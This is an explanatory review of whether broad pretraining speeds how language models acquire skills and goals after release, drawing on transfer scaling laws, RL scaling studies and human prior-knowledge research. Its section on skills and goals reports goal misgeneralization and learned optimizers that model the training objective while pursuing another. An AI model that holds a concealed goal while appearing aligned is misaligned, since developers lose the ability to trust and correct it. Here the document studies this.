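# Does broad pretraining make AI models faster at acquiring goals and skills after deployment?

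## What it means for a model to learn faster after release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making an AI language model. The model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and most of what it can do later depends on this stage. In broad pretraining, the text comes from many fields and kinds of writing, such as case law, chemistry, computer code and forum arguments. After release, the model's behavior changes in response to new tasks, new instructions and sometimes further training. People who already know a subject often learn more of it easily, and researchers disagree about whether the same is true of AI models. The answer matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a model that needs little experience to gain a skill may also need little to acquire a goal that its developer never intended.

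### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that turn raw text into a product. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this step many times produces a base model.

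A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked multiplication, which a model can continue correctly only if it has something like the method for multiplying. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model needs some representation of what each rival wants.

A base model continues text and is at best a rudimentary assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

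Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one model family. Training the larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 of those days, and everything afterwards took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller model's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens. Post-training, the stage that gives an assistant its manners and limits, used 45 billion for the whole family, less than a hundredth as many.

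### How a released model can change

A finished model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context, which is all the text in front of it at that moment. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write this as a policy π_θ(· | c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. Experience can therefore alter later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context. In practice, this gives three routes: changing the weights, adding to the context during a conversation, and having software fill the context from a store that outlasts the conversation.

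The quickest way for a model to learn after release is from its current input. If a user pastes in five examples of a house style, the model writes the sixth piece in that style. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, calls it an incomplete solution because the system discards what it learned after every use and has to learn it again.

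Saved notes make the effect last. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets Claude models create, edit and delete files that persist between sessions, and read them back when needed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) retrieves a written skill, applies it, and rewrites it based on the result. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. The same paper says most agents run on frozen models because repeated weight updates are costly and complicated. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that as a store of notes grows, stale and low-quality entries get in the way of useful ones, so the system also needs a way to discard entries.

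The remaining route is to change the weights again. A developer may do this to keep a product current, and anyone who can download a model's weights may do it for their own purposes. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning as a service, though OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to a notice in its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. A weight update takes up no room in the context and needs no retrieval, but it can damage unrelated abilities.

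Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning from past attempts replayed in the context with learning through reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four working environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time when it carried nothing over from earlier tasks. Replaying its past attempts in the context raised that to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. This was one small model and a short training run, but the result suggests that learning after release does not always require changes to the weights.

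### Three things that "more pretraining" can mean

A newer model has usually been trained on more data, and more varied data, than its predecessor, and it usually has more parameters. Any of these three differences could change how it learns later, and their separate effects cannot be determined by comparing two commercial models.

The effect of model size is the easiest to isolate. The two Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on the same mixture of text in similar amounts (5.93 and 5.5 trillion tokens), so a difference between them is mostly due to size. The effect of the amount of training text is harder to isolate. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3, which is as large as the larger Olmo 3 model, trained on roughly six times as many tokens, but its developers also used different text and a different training recipe.

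Breadth is the hardest to isolate because changing the number of tasks also changes the total number of training examples, the number per task, or both. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 mathematical tasks, always for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples in total. A network trained on one task saw all 1.28 million on that task, while a network trained on 16 saw about 80,000 per task, if the mixture was even. Keeping the number per task constant would have made the total grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

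Variety also makes it more likely that pretraining included a task closely related to the new one, so a gain that seems to come from general breadth may come largely from that one task. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on twenty examples of finding the number before a given number. A network pretrained on eight tasks reached 72% accuracy. When the researchers removed one of the eight, finding the number *after* a given number, accuracy fell to 17%, though the removal also changed how much practice the other tasks received.

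Size and diversity are also hard to separate in studies of real text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model pretrained with a large, diverse set of reasoning examples scored about nine points higher on average than one pretrained with a smaller, narrower set. Adding the narrow set to the large one barely improved scores on reasoning tasks, which could mean that diversity produced the earlier gain, but could also reflect diminishing returns from more data. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (Estève, Servan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating diversity. It compared text chosen for diversity with a random sample of similar size, using French language models and a fixed computing budget. On some tasks, the diverse selection gave scores up to 10 points higher when the researchers trained only the model's final layer. This result concerns breadth, but it measures the level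 a model reaches, not how quickly it gets there.

### Skills and goals

A skill is the ability to do a kind of task. A goal here means an outcome that a model's behaviour steadily favours across situations. Observers infer it from the behaviour, and the term implies nothing about feelings or wishes. A model can keep a skill in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, so the right kind of variety mattered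 more than the number of levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the distinction between goals and capabilities beyond game-playing agents. It defines a model's goals as the capabilities it displays without any tuning. A released model may therefore have a skill that serves an aim it does not pursue. A little training could be enough to make it pursue that aim habitually, because it would only have to learn when to use the skill.

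Working out a task's goal is also different from coming to hold that goal. Base models constantly work out goals. In the story of the two rivals, for example, the text that follows depends on what each character wants, and the model can represent both aims without acting on either outside the story. Recognising a task from a few examples is similar. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition from learning a new task and show that models can do fairly well through recognition alone, even when the examples lack correct labels.

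*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) stated this distinction early, for trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. Such a system might internalise the objective its developers trained it on and pursue it, or it might only model that objective as a fact about its surroundings while pursuing something else. Both systems could describe the objective equally well and behave identically for a long time.

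*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied where present language models store a goal while writing short programs with several steps. The evidence suggests that the model repeatedly rereads its current aim from the instructions and compares it with the work done so far, rather than carrying the aim forward from token to token. When the researchers intervened in the middle of a step to change what certain internal components read from the instructions, the model began writing a different step. A goal of this kind lasts only as long as the text that states it remains in the model's input.

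Deleting the text is therefore a useful test of where a goal is stored. If an assistant favours one supplier because a user said so, the preference ends with the conversation. If the instruction is in a memory file, the preference returns in each new session until somebody removes the file. If the preference persists in a fresh session with no file and no instruction, it is stored in the weights, and only further training will reliably remove it. "Acquiring a goal quickly" could refer to any of these cases, and some should worry a developer much more than others.

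### What "faster" can mean

Suppose two models take the same test before and after learning from the same 100 examples. Model A rises from 40% correct to 70%, and model B from 60% to 80%. Which learned faster?

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list the usual ways to measure the benefit of earlier learning: the score before any new learning, the final score, the total score accumulated during learning, the ratio between two learners' totals, and the time needed to reach a set level. Physics teachers also use the normalised gain, which *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) defines as the points gained divided by the points available to gain. The normalised gain is 30/60 for A and 20/40 for B, so each has removed half of its errors.

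We can estimate the scores between the two tests by assuming that each example removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. For both models, the error rate after *n* examples is then its starting value times 2^(−n/100).

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before learning | 40% | 60% | B |
| Score after 100 examples | 70% | 80% | B |
| Average score over the 100 examples | about 57% | about 71% | B |
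| Examples needed to reach 70% | 100 | about 42 | B |
| Points gained | 30 | 20 | A |
| Share of errors removed | half | half | neither |

The fourth row is what people usually mean by sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. It is also the easiest row to misread. Under the assumption above, A reaches 60% after about 58 examples and needs another 42 to reach 70%, as B does. From 60% onward, their curves are the same. Pretraining gave B a head start equal to about 58 examples, but did not make it better at learning from each example. If B had reached 70% after 20 examples, the head start would not explain the whole difference.

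Taylor and Stone consider no single measure sufficient. The score before learning does not measure learning, and the time to reach a threshold depends on the threshold chosen; B needs no examples to reach 55%. The tie in the last row also depends on the choice of measure. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) finds that normalised gain favours groups that start with higher scores, and recommends dividing the gain by the spread of scores instead. A is ahead on another reasonable scale, the odds of a right answer, because A's odds multiply by 3.5 and B's by about 2.7.

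Learning speed also depends on the training procedure, so a fair comparison has to try more than one setting. Meng and colleagues compared a pretrained network with an untrained one after twenty examples of new tasks. The pretrained network led by about 12 points when each weight adjustment was small, but by only 3 when the adjustments were thirty times larger.

The comparison can leave out the cost of pretraining, because the developer has already paid it by the time of release. There are three main views on how pretraining affects the learning curve after that. The first is that broad pretraining speeds later learning, so a model with wider knowledge learns more from each new example. The second is that pretraining only raises the starting level, so the better-prepared model begins ahead but then improves no faster than another model would from the same score. The third is that long pretraining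 makes models harder to change, so beyond some point a more heavily trained model needs more examples to learn something new, or loses more of its old abilities in learning it.

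## What prior knowledge does to human learning

Psychologists have tested the first two of these views on people for decades. In 1968 the educational psychologist David Ausubel called existing knowledge the most important influence on learning, and later researchers named this idea the knowledge-is-power hypothesis. Good evidence supports it, but much of that evidence comes from measuring how much people know at the end of a lesson, which also depends on how much they knew at the start.

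### Knowledge that speeds learning

In a 1972 experiment, Bransford and Johnson had people read a description of washing clothes. They told some readers the topic beforehand, some afterwards, and some not at all. Those told beforehand understood the passage far better and remembered far more of it, as Brod (2021) recounts in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*. Every reader knew how to wash clothes, but only this group could use that knowledge while reading.

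People also tend to remember new information better when it agrees with what they already know. According to Brod, this is probably because they store it in more detail and can search their memory for it more easily. Knowledge also lets people group items into larger units, called chunks. William Chase and Herbert Simon popularized this idea in 1973 with their work on chess. A strong player can take in a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while a beginner has to remember each piece.

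Few experiments on people control what the participants knew beforehand, but researchers can control this in rats by teaching them everything relevant to the task. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats to find six flavours of food in six sand wells, each always in the same place. A rat tasted a flavour in a start box and then had to dig in the right well to get more. With one trial per flavour in each session, the rats took about ten sessions to do reliably better than chance. The researchers then replaced two of the flavours and their wells with new ones and gave the rats a single trial on each new pair. A day later, the rats dug mostly in the correct new well.

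Eight of these rats later had to learn six new pairs in a different room. They improved no faster there than untrained rats had in the first room, despite months of practice at this kind of task. Their advantage came from knowing the first arena, not from becoming better learners in general.

In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) measured how much prior knowledge sped up learning in rats. The rats first learned six flavour-place pairs in a maze over six to eight weeks. The researchers then replaced three of the flavours, later the other three, and finally all six at once. The rats needed an average of 1.08 sessions to learn new pairs, compared with 16.25 for the original ones.

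That ratio overstates the gain, because in the first ten days of training the rats improved mainly by learning general habits, such as not returning to an arm of the maze they had already visited. Without those days, the comparison is still roughly six sessions to one. The rats also started at about chance on the new pairs, so they had no head start in their scores. This is good evidence that knowledge can speed learning itself, although it comes from five rats learning new facts that fitted exactly into a structure they already knew.

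### Final scores and gains

Studies of students give a less clear answer. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. It separated two questions that earlier researchers had often confused, whether prior knowledge predicts what students know at the end and whether it predicts how much they learn. It reports both relationships as correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

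| Prior knowledge compared with | Average correlation | Number of effects | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after learning | 0.53 | 7,772 | 476 |
| Normalised gain (share of available points gained) | −0.06 | 697 | 69 |
| Points gained | −0.26 | 307 | 50 |

Students who knew more at the start usually knew more at the end, but on average they gained fewer points. Prior knowledge had no detectable relationship with normalised gain, which is the share of the points still available to a student that the student gained.

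The first two rows can both be true. Suppose three students score 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 before a course, and each then removes half of their errors. They finish with 60, 70 and 80. Prior knowledge predicts the final scores perfectly, but every normalised gain is one half, and the weakest student gained the most points. Prior knowledge would also have predicted the final scores perfectly if none of the students had learned anything.

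For points gained, the relationship has an exact form. Let *r* be the correlation between scores before and after learning, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the two sets of scores. The correlation between starting score and points gained is then

(*r* *s*₂ − *s*₁) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2 *r* *s*₁ *s*₂).

If *r* is 0.53 and the spread of scores stays the same, this comes to −0.48. It reaches zero only if the spread grows almost 1.9-fold during the course. Weaker students can therefore catch up even when prior knowledge correlates strongly with final scores.

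Measuring learning by points gained puts knowledgeable students at a disadvantage because they have fewer points left to gain. Normalised gain corrects for this and, if anything, favours them, yet even on that measure they show no advantage on average.

Results vary widely around this average, however. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain almost anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. Part of the variation is related to the type of teaching. Knowledgeable students tended to gain more when the instruction was demanding and less when it was heavily guided. They also did better when the teaching included written material (a correlation of 0.22) than when it did not (−0.19).

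One explanation Simonsmeier and colleagues offer is that the same knowledge helps in some ways and hinders in others, so the effects often cancel out. Another is that learners need a certain minimum of knowledge and benefit little from anything beyond it. A child has to understand whole numbers before learning fractions, but being slightly quicker at whole-number sums may not help. Schools mostly teach fractions to children who already understand whole numbers, so studies of ordinary classes would find little effect even if the minimum were essential.

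The studies also leave open whether prior knowledge causes people to learn more from a lesson. In nine of them, researchers randomly assigned some learners to receive extra knowledge before the main lesson. Those learners knew more at the end, but that may be only because they knew more at the start. None of the studies that measured gains randomly assigned prior knowledge.

A newer experiment found the same pattern. Wang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prior Knowledge and Integrated Metacognitive Support in Hypermedia Learning*, gave 103 undergraduates about 40 minutes with online text, images and videos on the circulatory system. Students who knew more beforehand scored higher afterwards, but prior knowledge had no significant relationship with the share of available points they gained. Half the students also received instruction and prompts on planning their study and checking their understanding.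 This help raised final scores by about 3.5 points out of 23 among the less knowledgeable students and by less than one point among the others. Prior knowledge may therefore matter more when the teaching leaves more of the work to the learner.

### Different starting points, similar speeds

Two tests, one before and one after, can't show the course of learning in between. Online practice systems record every attempt, and Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) used 1.3 million such records in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. The records came from 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and language courses from elementary school to college. The researchers fitted a model in which a student's chance of answering correctly, expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), follows a straight line:

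log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts.

Students and skills can differ in both starting level and learning rate. Students in the lower half began at about 55% correct and those in the upper half at about 75%, but both groups improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points per attempt. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about four. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, those at the same percentiles needed about eight and seven attempts.

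This is the head-start view applied to human learning. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali replicated the result in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, using data from over 15,000 students. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) also found that chemistry students at two-year colleges who had weaker mathematics started lower on topics that needed it, but improved at almost the same rate as their classmates.

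The finding is less secure than these replications suggest. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the same model using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. In the 20 datasets where the comparison was possible, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed. One likely reason is that people usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through a hundred attempts is nearly flat for everyone. A few long runs of practice can also dominate the data. In one dataset, 16% of the runs supplied 80% of the observations.

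When Lee and colleagues fitted the model only to runs of ten attempts or fewer, some of the differences in students' learning rates were large. Their figures for one high-school geometry dataset imply that a student one standard deviation above the average rate learned about three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. In one dataset from a fractions tutor, the faster student learned only about 25% faster. Short runs are not a fair sample either, because some students stop early after mastering a skill and others after giving up.

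A different problem, which Skycak raises in *Critique of Paper*, is that students had usually had a lecture or some reading before their first recorded attempt. Someone who learned a lot from the lecture would start at a high level in the data, and the model would count that fast learning as prior knowledge. Students can also move through a course at different speeds. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* reports that the fastest of a group learning Python moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. But this measures lessons completed per session, so it doesn't contradict similar improvement per attempt.

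If learning rates are almost identical, prior knowledge can have little influence on them. If they vary as much as Lee and colleagues' shorter runs suggest, we don't yet know whether the faster learners knew more to begin with. The type of teaching also matters. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger says that the systems in the 2023 study all create favourable conditions, with students actively answering questions and getting immediate feedback. Less prepared students could be expected to keep up under those conditions.

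### When knowledge helps and when it gets in the way

Brod responded to the meta-analysis by proposing that prior knowledge reliably helps only if the learner activates it, it is relevant to the task, and it is congruent with the new material, meaning that the two agree. The meta-analysis could not test this properly, because a test of what students know doesn't measure whether they used that knowledge during the lesson.

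The washing-clothes experiment shows the importance of activation. Brod illustrates the importance of relevance with the Baker–baker paradox. People find it much harder to learn that a stranger's surname is Baker than that the stranger is a baker. They may know another Baker, but that gives them no meaningful way to connect the name with the new face. The profession brings up a network of related knowledge, so they can picture the face under a baker's hat.

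Irrelevant knowledge can also harm learning. In another study Brod describes, football experts memorised lists of animal names that were also football team names. They later falsely remembered more unlisted animals than non-experts did, and these were also team names. With lists of body parts, the experts had no more false memories than non-experts.

Congruence is a matter of degree, as Brod illustrates with three facts about whales. Learning that whales live in the Arctic Ocean only adds a detail to what most people know. Learning that killer whales belong to the dolphin family requires them to redraw a distinction within a category. Learning that whales are mammals requires someone who thinks of them as fish to move the whole category. The more a learner has to reorganise, the harder the new fact is to learn. Brod notes an exception, which is that learners may remember information well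 when it clashes with their expectations sharply enough to surprise them.

Correct knowledge can also hinder learning and problem-solving. Simonsmeier and colleagues give the example of children whose fluency with whole numbers interferes with learning fractions, which look similar but follow different rules. Experienced problem-solvers can miss a better solution because they focus on the features that mattered in the past.

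Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce the benefit of prior knowledge deliberately. *The Role of Prior Knowledge and Intelligence in Gaining from a Training* (Thurn, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2022) studied two groups of 251 and 566 Swiss schoolchildren, some of whom had earlier taken a unit on floating and sinking that introduced density. All the children then had three lessons on proportional reasoning, which used either density or speed as the example. The researchers expected the earlier unit to help most in the density version, but the results did not support this. Children with better general mathematics did gain more from the lessons. In this case broad competence was more useful than experience with a closely matched topic, although the researchers only measured mathematical ability and did not vary it experimentally.

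Buchin and Mulligan trained people for three days on topics within a field and then tested how they learned new material. Hendrick, on the blog *The Learning Dispatch*, presents the experiment as a challenge to the assumption that prior knowledge makes learning easier. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) cites a study by Witherby and Carpenter, who found that existing knowledge of a field predicted new learning in it. A few days of study may build a much less developed framework of knowledge than years of interest in a subject. People with years of interest may also differ in motivation or ability, which makes studies like Witherby and Carpenter's harder to interpret.

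### What might carry over to a neural network

These results suggest that prior knowledge should speed up any learner most when new facts fit a structure it already has, as with the rats' new flavours, and little or not at all when the structure is new, as in the second room. A language model that has read a great deal of contract law might need few examples to learn a new kind of clause, but have no advantage in learning the rules of an invented game. A model should also need more examples to learn material that contradicts what it has learned than material that adds to it. If there is a minimum level of useful knowledge, extra pretraining should speed up learning until the model reaches that level and have little further effect after that.

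The human averages are a poor guide to how large these effects would be in a model. Students in the same class differ less in what they know than two networks do when one has seen a thousand times as much text as the other. Students' knowledge is also correlated with their intelligence, interest and schooling. Training two otherwise identical networks on different data and then giving both the same new task would isolate the effect of prior learning far better than most classroom studies can.

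Rats and language models also differ in how they learn. Bhattarai and Dragoi's rats improved on new pairs only after a period of rest or sleep. The fast learning disappeared when the researchers disrupted a particular pattern of activity during that period in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. Tse and colleagues found that rats needed the hippocampus to learn a new pair but could still remember it if they lost the hippocampus two days later, because the memory had by then become established elsewhere in the brain. A standard language model has no equivalent process for moving what it learns from its context into its weights.

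## The view that broad pretraining speeds later learning

A developer can still put new material into a model's weights by fine-tuning it. The first of the three views is that a model with broad pretraining needs less of that material to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) quantified this reduction in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*.

### What pretraining is worth in data

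They trained networks to predict Python code, varying both the size of the network and the amount of Python over about four orders of magnitude. Some networks started from random weights, which researchers call training from scratch. Others had first learned to predict ordinary text, and a third group had learned from a mixture of half text and half code in languages other than Python. For each pretrained network, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch network of the same size would have needed to match it. This is the effective data transferred, D_T, and a simple formula fitted it well:

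D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning set, and N is roughly the number of parameters. The other three values are constants that depend on the pretraining data, the new material and the type of network. The last two columns below show the formula's results for models fine-tuned on one million characters of Python.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β | D_T, 1 billion parameters | D_T, 10 billion parameters |
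|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 2.1 billion | 5.0 billion |

For the smaller model pretrained on text, (D_F)^α is about 12 and N^β is about 2,630, so the product 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 is about 600 million. One million characters of Python therefore trained this model about as well as 600 million would have trained a network with no pretraining. A model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much effective data, regardless of what data it was pretrained on.

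The pretraining data changes down each column of the table, and this comparison is closer to the question of breadth than the one across each row, where only model size changes. With a million characters of Python, adding other programming languages to pretraining multiplied the effective data by about 3.5. By the formula, this multiplier is about 11 × (D_F)^(−0.084), so it falls to about 2.4 with a hundred million characters.

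The mixture with code was more varied, but it was also more like Python. Java and C, unlike English prose, share loops, functions and variable names with Python. The benefit could therefore come from this similarity rather than from breadth.

Ordinary web text also contains some Python, so the models pretrained on "text" may already have learned some Python before fine-tuning. At that point, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much real Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had explained the original result, this addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the benefit was true transfer from text.

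The formula applies only when Python is scarce, meaning less than a tenth of the amount a model would need to get 99% of the benefit of unlimited data. When Python was plentiful, pretraining could do harm. Networks with about a million parameters ended up worse at Python if they had pretrained on text first, and some never caught up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of their size needs. The researchers called this ossification because the weights seemed to have become hard to change. They did not investigate whether better training settings would have fixed it, and they thought large models might behave differently. Later research on plasticity loss studies the same problem.

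They also tested only one target, Python, and used training settings that earlier work had tuned for learning ordinary text from scratch.

### Faster learning or a longer head start

A saving of 600 million characters could be just a head start. In that case, pretraining would replace the same amount of Python data no matter how much fine-tuning followed, and α would be zero. A pretrained model would then learn exactly as much from each new character as a from-scratch model with the same score.

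Because the measured α is above zero, the formula implies that a pretrained model improves more from additional data than a from-scratch model with the same score. If the billion-parameter model pretrained on text receives a second million characters of Python, its total effective data rises from about 602 million to about 683 million characters. A from-scratch model starting at the same score would need about 81 million more characters to improve as much. For the model also pretrained on code, the equivalent figure is about 144 million. This strongly supports the view, if learning faster means improving more quickly from the same starting score.

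It doesn't follow that the pretrained model is a better learner in general, because two models with the same score can have different gaps in what they have learned. The from-scratch model has already been trained on some 600 million characters of Python, so the next page probably repeats much of what it has learned. The pretrained model may have reached the same score through what it learned about English and document structure, and still have the easy parts of Python left to learn.

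The advantage also shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Doubling that data doubles a from-scratch model's effective data but raises the text-pretrained model's by only about 13%. Pretraining on text multiplies the billion-parameter model's data about 600-fold at a million characters and, if the formula still holds there, about 14-fold at a hundred million.

Pretraining also reduces the data needed for tasks outside language. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews models of how atoms interact, for which each training example can require an expensive calculation. In one study it covers, fine-tuned models of gold surfaces matched or beat models trained from scratch while using 2–10% of the data. In another, models of a copper–hydrogen system and a titanium alloy needed 10–20%. However, pretraining can reduce accuracy when the new material differs greatly from those used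 in pretraining, according to the review. These studies compare pretraining with no pretraining, so they don't show how much the breadth of the pretraining contributed.

Broad data may help while a model is learning something new, as well as beforehand. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) tested moving some of the general web text from the first stage of training to the second, with the total number of training steps fixed. Developers usually mix in old data to stop a model forgetting earlier tasks, but here it also improved performance on the new task. At the best mixture for each subject, the improvement was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

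### Larger models learn more from each example

The transfer law is about predicting text, but developers also train models through reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied this with over 50,000 mathematics problems and seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong, L, after training on D problems, and fitted the line

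log L = E − r × log D.

The constant E sets the level of a model's errors and r sets how quickly they fall, so the formula separates a head start from faster learning. Doubling the number of training problems multiplies a model's error rate by 2^(−r), whatever the value of E. If pretraining only lowered E, r would be the same for every model.

The value of r rose with model size, following the curve r = r_max / (1 + N₀/N), where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is the number at which r reaches half of r_max. The gains became much smaller above 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted closely.

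This is good evidence that larger models learn faster, but it doesn't show whether broad pretraining helps. The researchers chose models with a shared architecture so that size would be the only variable. A larger model may learn faster because it retained more from pretraining or because it has more capacity, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. The faster learning was also narrow. After training on mathematics, the models improved only marginally at coding and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

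Agents show a similar pattern, although what it means depends on how progress is measured. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to plan trips by looking up flights, hotels and other details. A plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as the budget. Each model first trained on the same 1,198 worked examples and then practised on the same 1,000 requests. The table gives their success rates when the reward during practice included partial credit. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

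| Parameters | Before training | After worked examples | After practice | Points gained in practice | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 6.9% | 33.1% | 26.2 | 6.7 |
| 3 billion | 0% | 12.2% | 47.0% | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% | 43.1 | 6.9 |

The largest model gained the most points from practice, and practice also eliminated the largest share of its failures (54%, compared with 28% for the smallest model). But practice multiplied the odds of success by nearly the same amount at every size, so by that measure the larger models started ahead but learned no faster.

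The worked examples seem to offer a fairer comparison because all three models began with success rates at or near zero. After training, the largest model's success rate was almost three times the smallest's. But the starting success rates hid a difference in ability, since the largest model's plans passed 56% of common-sense checks before this training and the smallest model's passed 30%.

### Why better pretraining could change the rate

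Mathematical theories of pretraining have often assumed something close to the head-start view. In many of them, a model that has pretrained on *m* examples and then learned from *n* new ones has an error of at most

m^(−a) + n^(−b),

where a and b are fixed. More pretraining shrinks the first term but leaves b alone, so new examples reduce the error at the same rate however good the pretraining was.

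Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, ask under what conditions pretraining would change the rate itself. They divide a model into a part that extracts useful features from the input, an adapter that transforms those features, and a final part that turns them into an answer. Pretraining supplies the first and last parts, so fine-tuning needs to train only the adapter. They call this arrangement caulking.

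One example is a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs and must now recognise them in clip art. If the model's features for the two kinds of image differ only by a rotation and a shift, an adapter needs to learn only that rotation and shift. This takes far fewer examples than learning from scratch what a bed looks like.

If more pretraining leaves a simpler adapter to learn, new examples reduce the error faster. In a simplified form of the result, the error falls roughly as n^(−2s/(2s+1)), where n is the number of examples and a larger s means a simpler adapter. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples when s is 1, and about 18 times as many when s is 2.

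The proof shows that this condition would be enough for faster learning, but not that real pretraining meets it. Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a model that meets it. In their small image experiments, larger pretrained networks worked well with simpler adapters, but these experiments again varied the size of the networks rather than the breadth of their pretraining.

### Supplying the knowledge that new material assumes

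The adapter theory resembles the idea, from research on people, that new facts are easier to learn when the learner already has the knowledge they build on. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this on language models with 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all written after the models' original training data ended. They gave some models synthetic textbooks on the concepts that the documents used without explaining, and gave others the works that the papers and opinions cited.

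Adding either the cited works or the textbooks to training on the documents and their paraphrases helped the models. The cited works helped more with recalling facts, while the textbooks helped more with questions that required combining facts, even though the textbooks contained the answers no more often. So a foundation in the subject seems to have helped the models connect new facts, as one would expect if prior knowledge assists learning.

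Two further results weaken this conclusion. First, adding background also increased the total amount of training text. When the researchers kept that total fixed, background knowledge was not consistently better than more paraphrases of the documents themselves. Second, the models did about as well when the textbooks came in the middle or at the end of training as when they came first. If a model needs the foundations to learn the rest efficiently, teaching them first should work best. However, training lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the order to matter.

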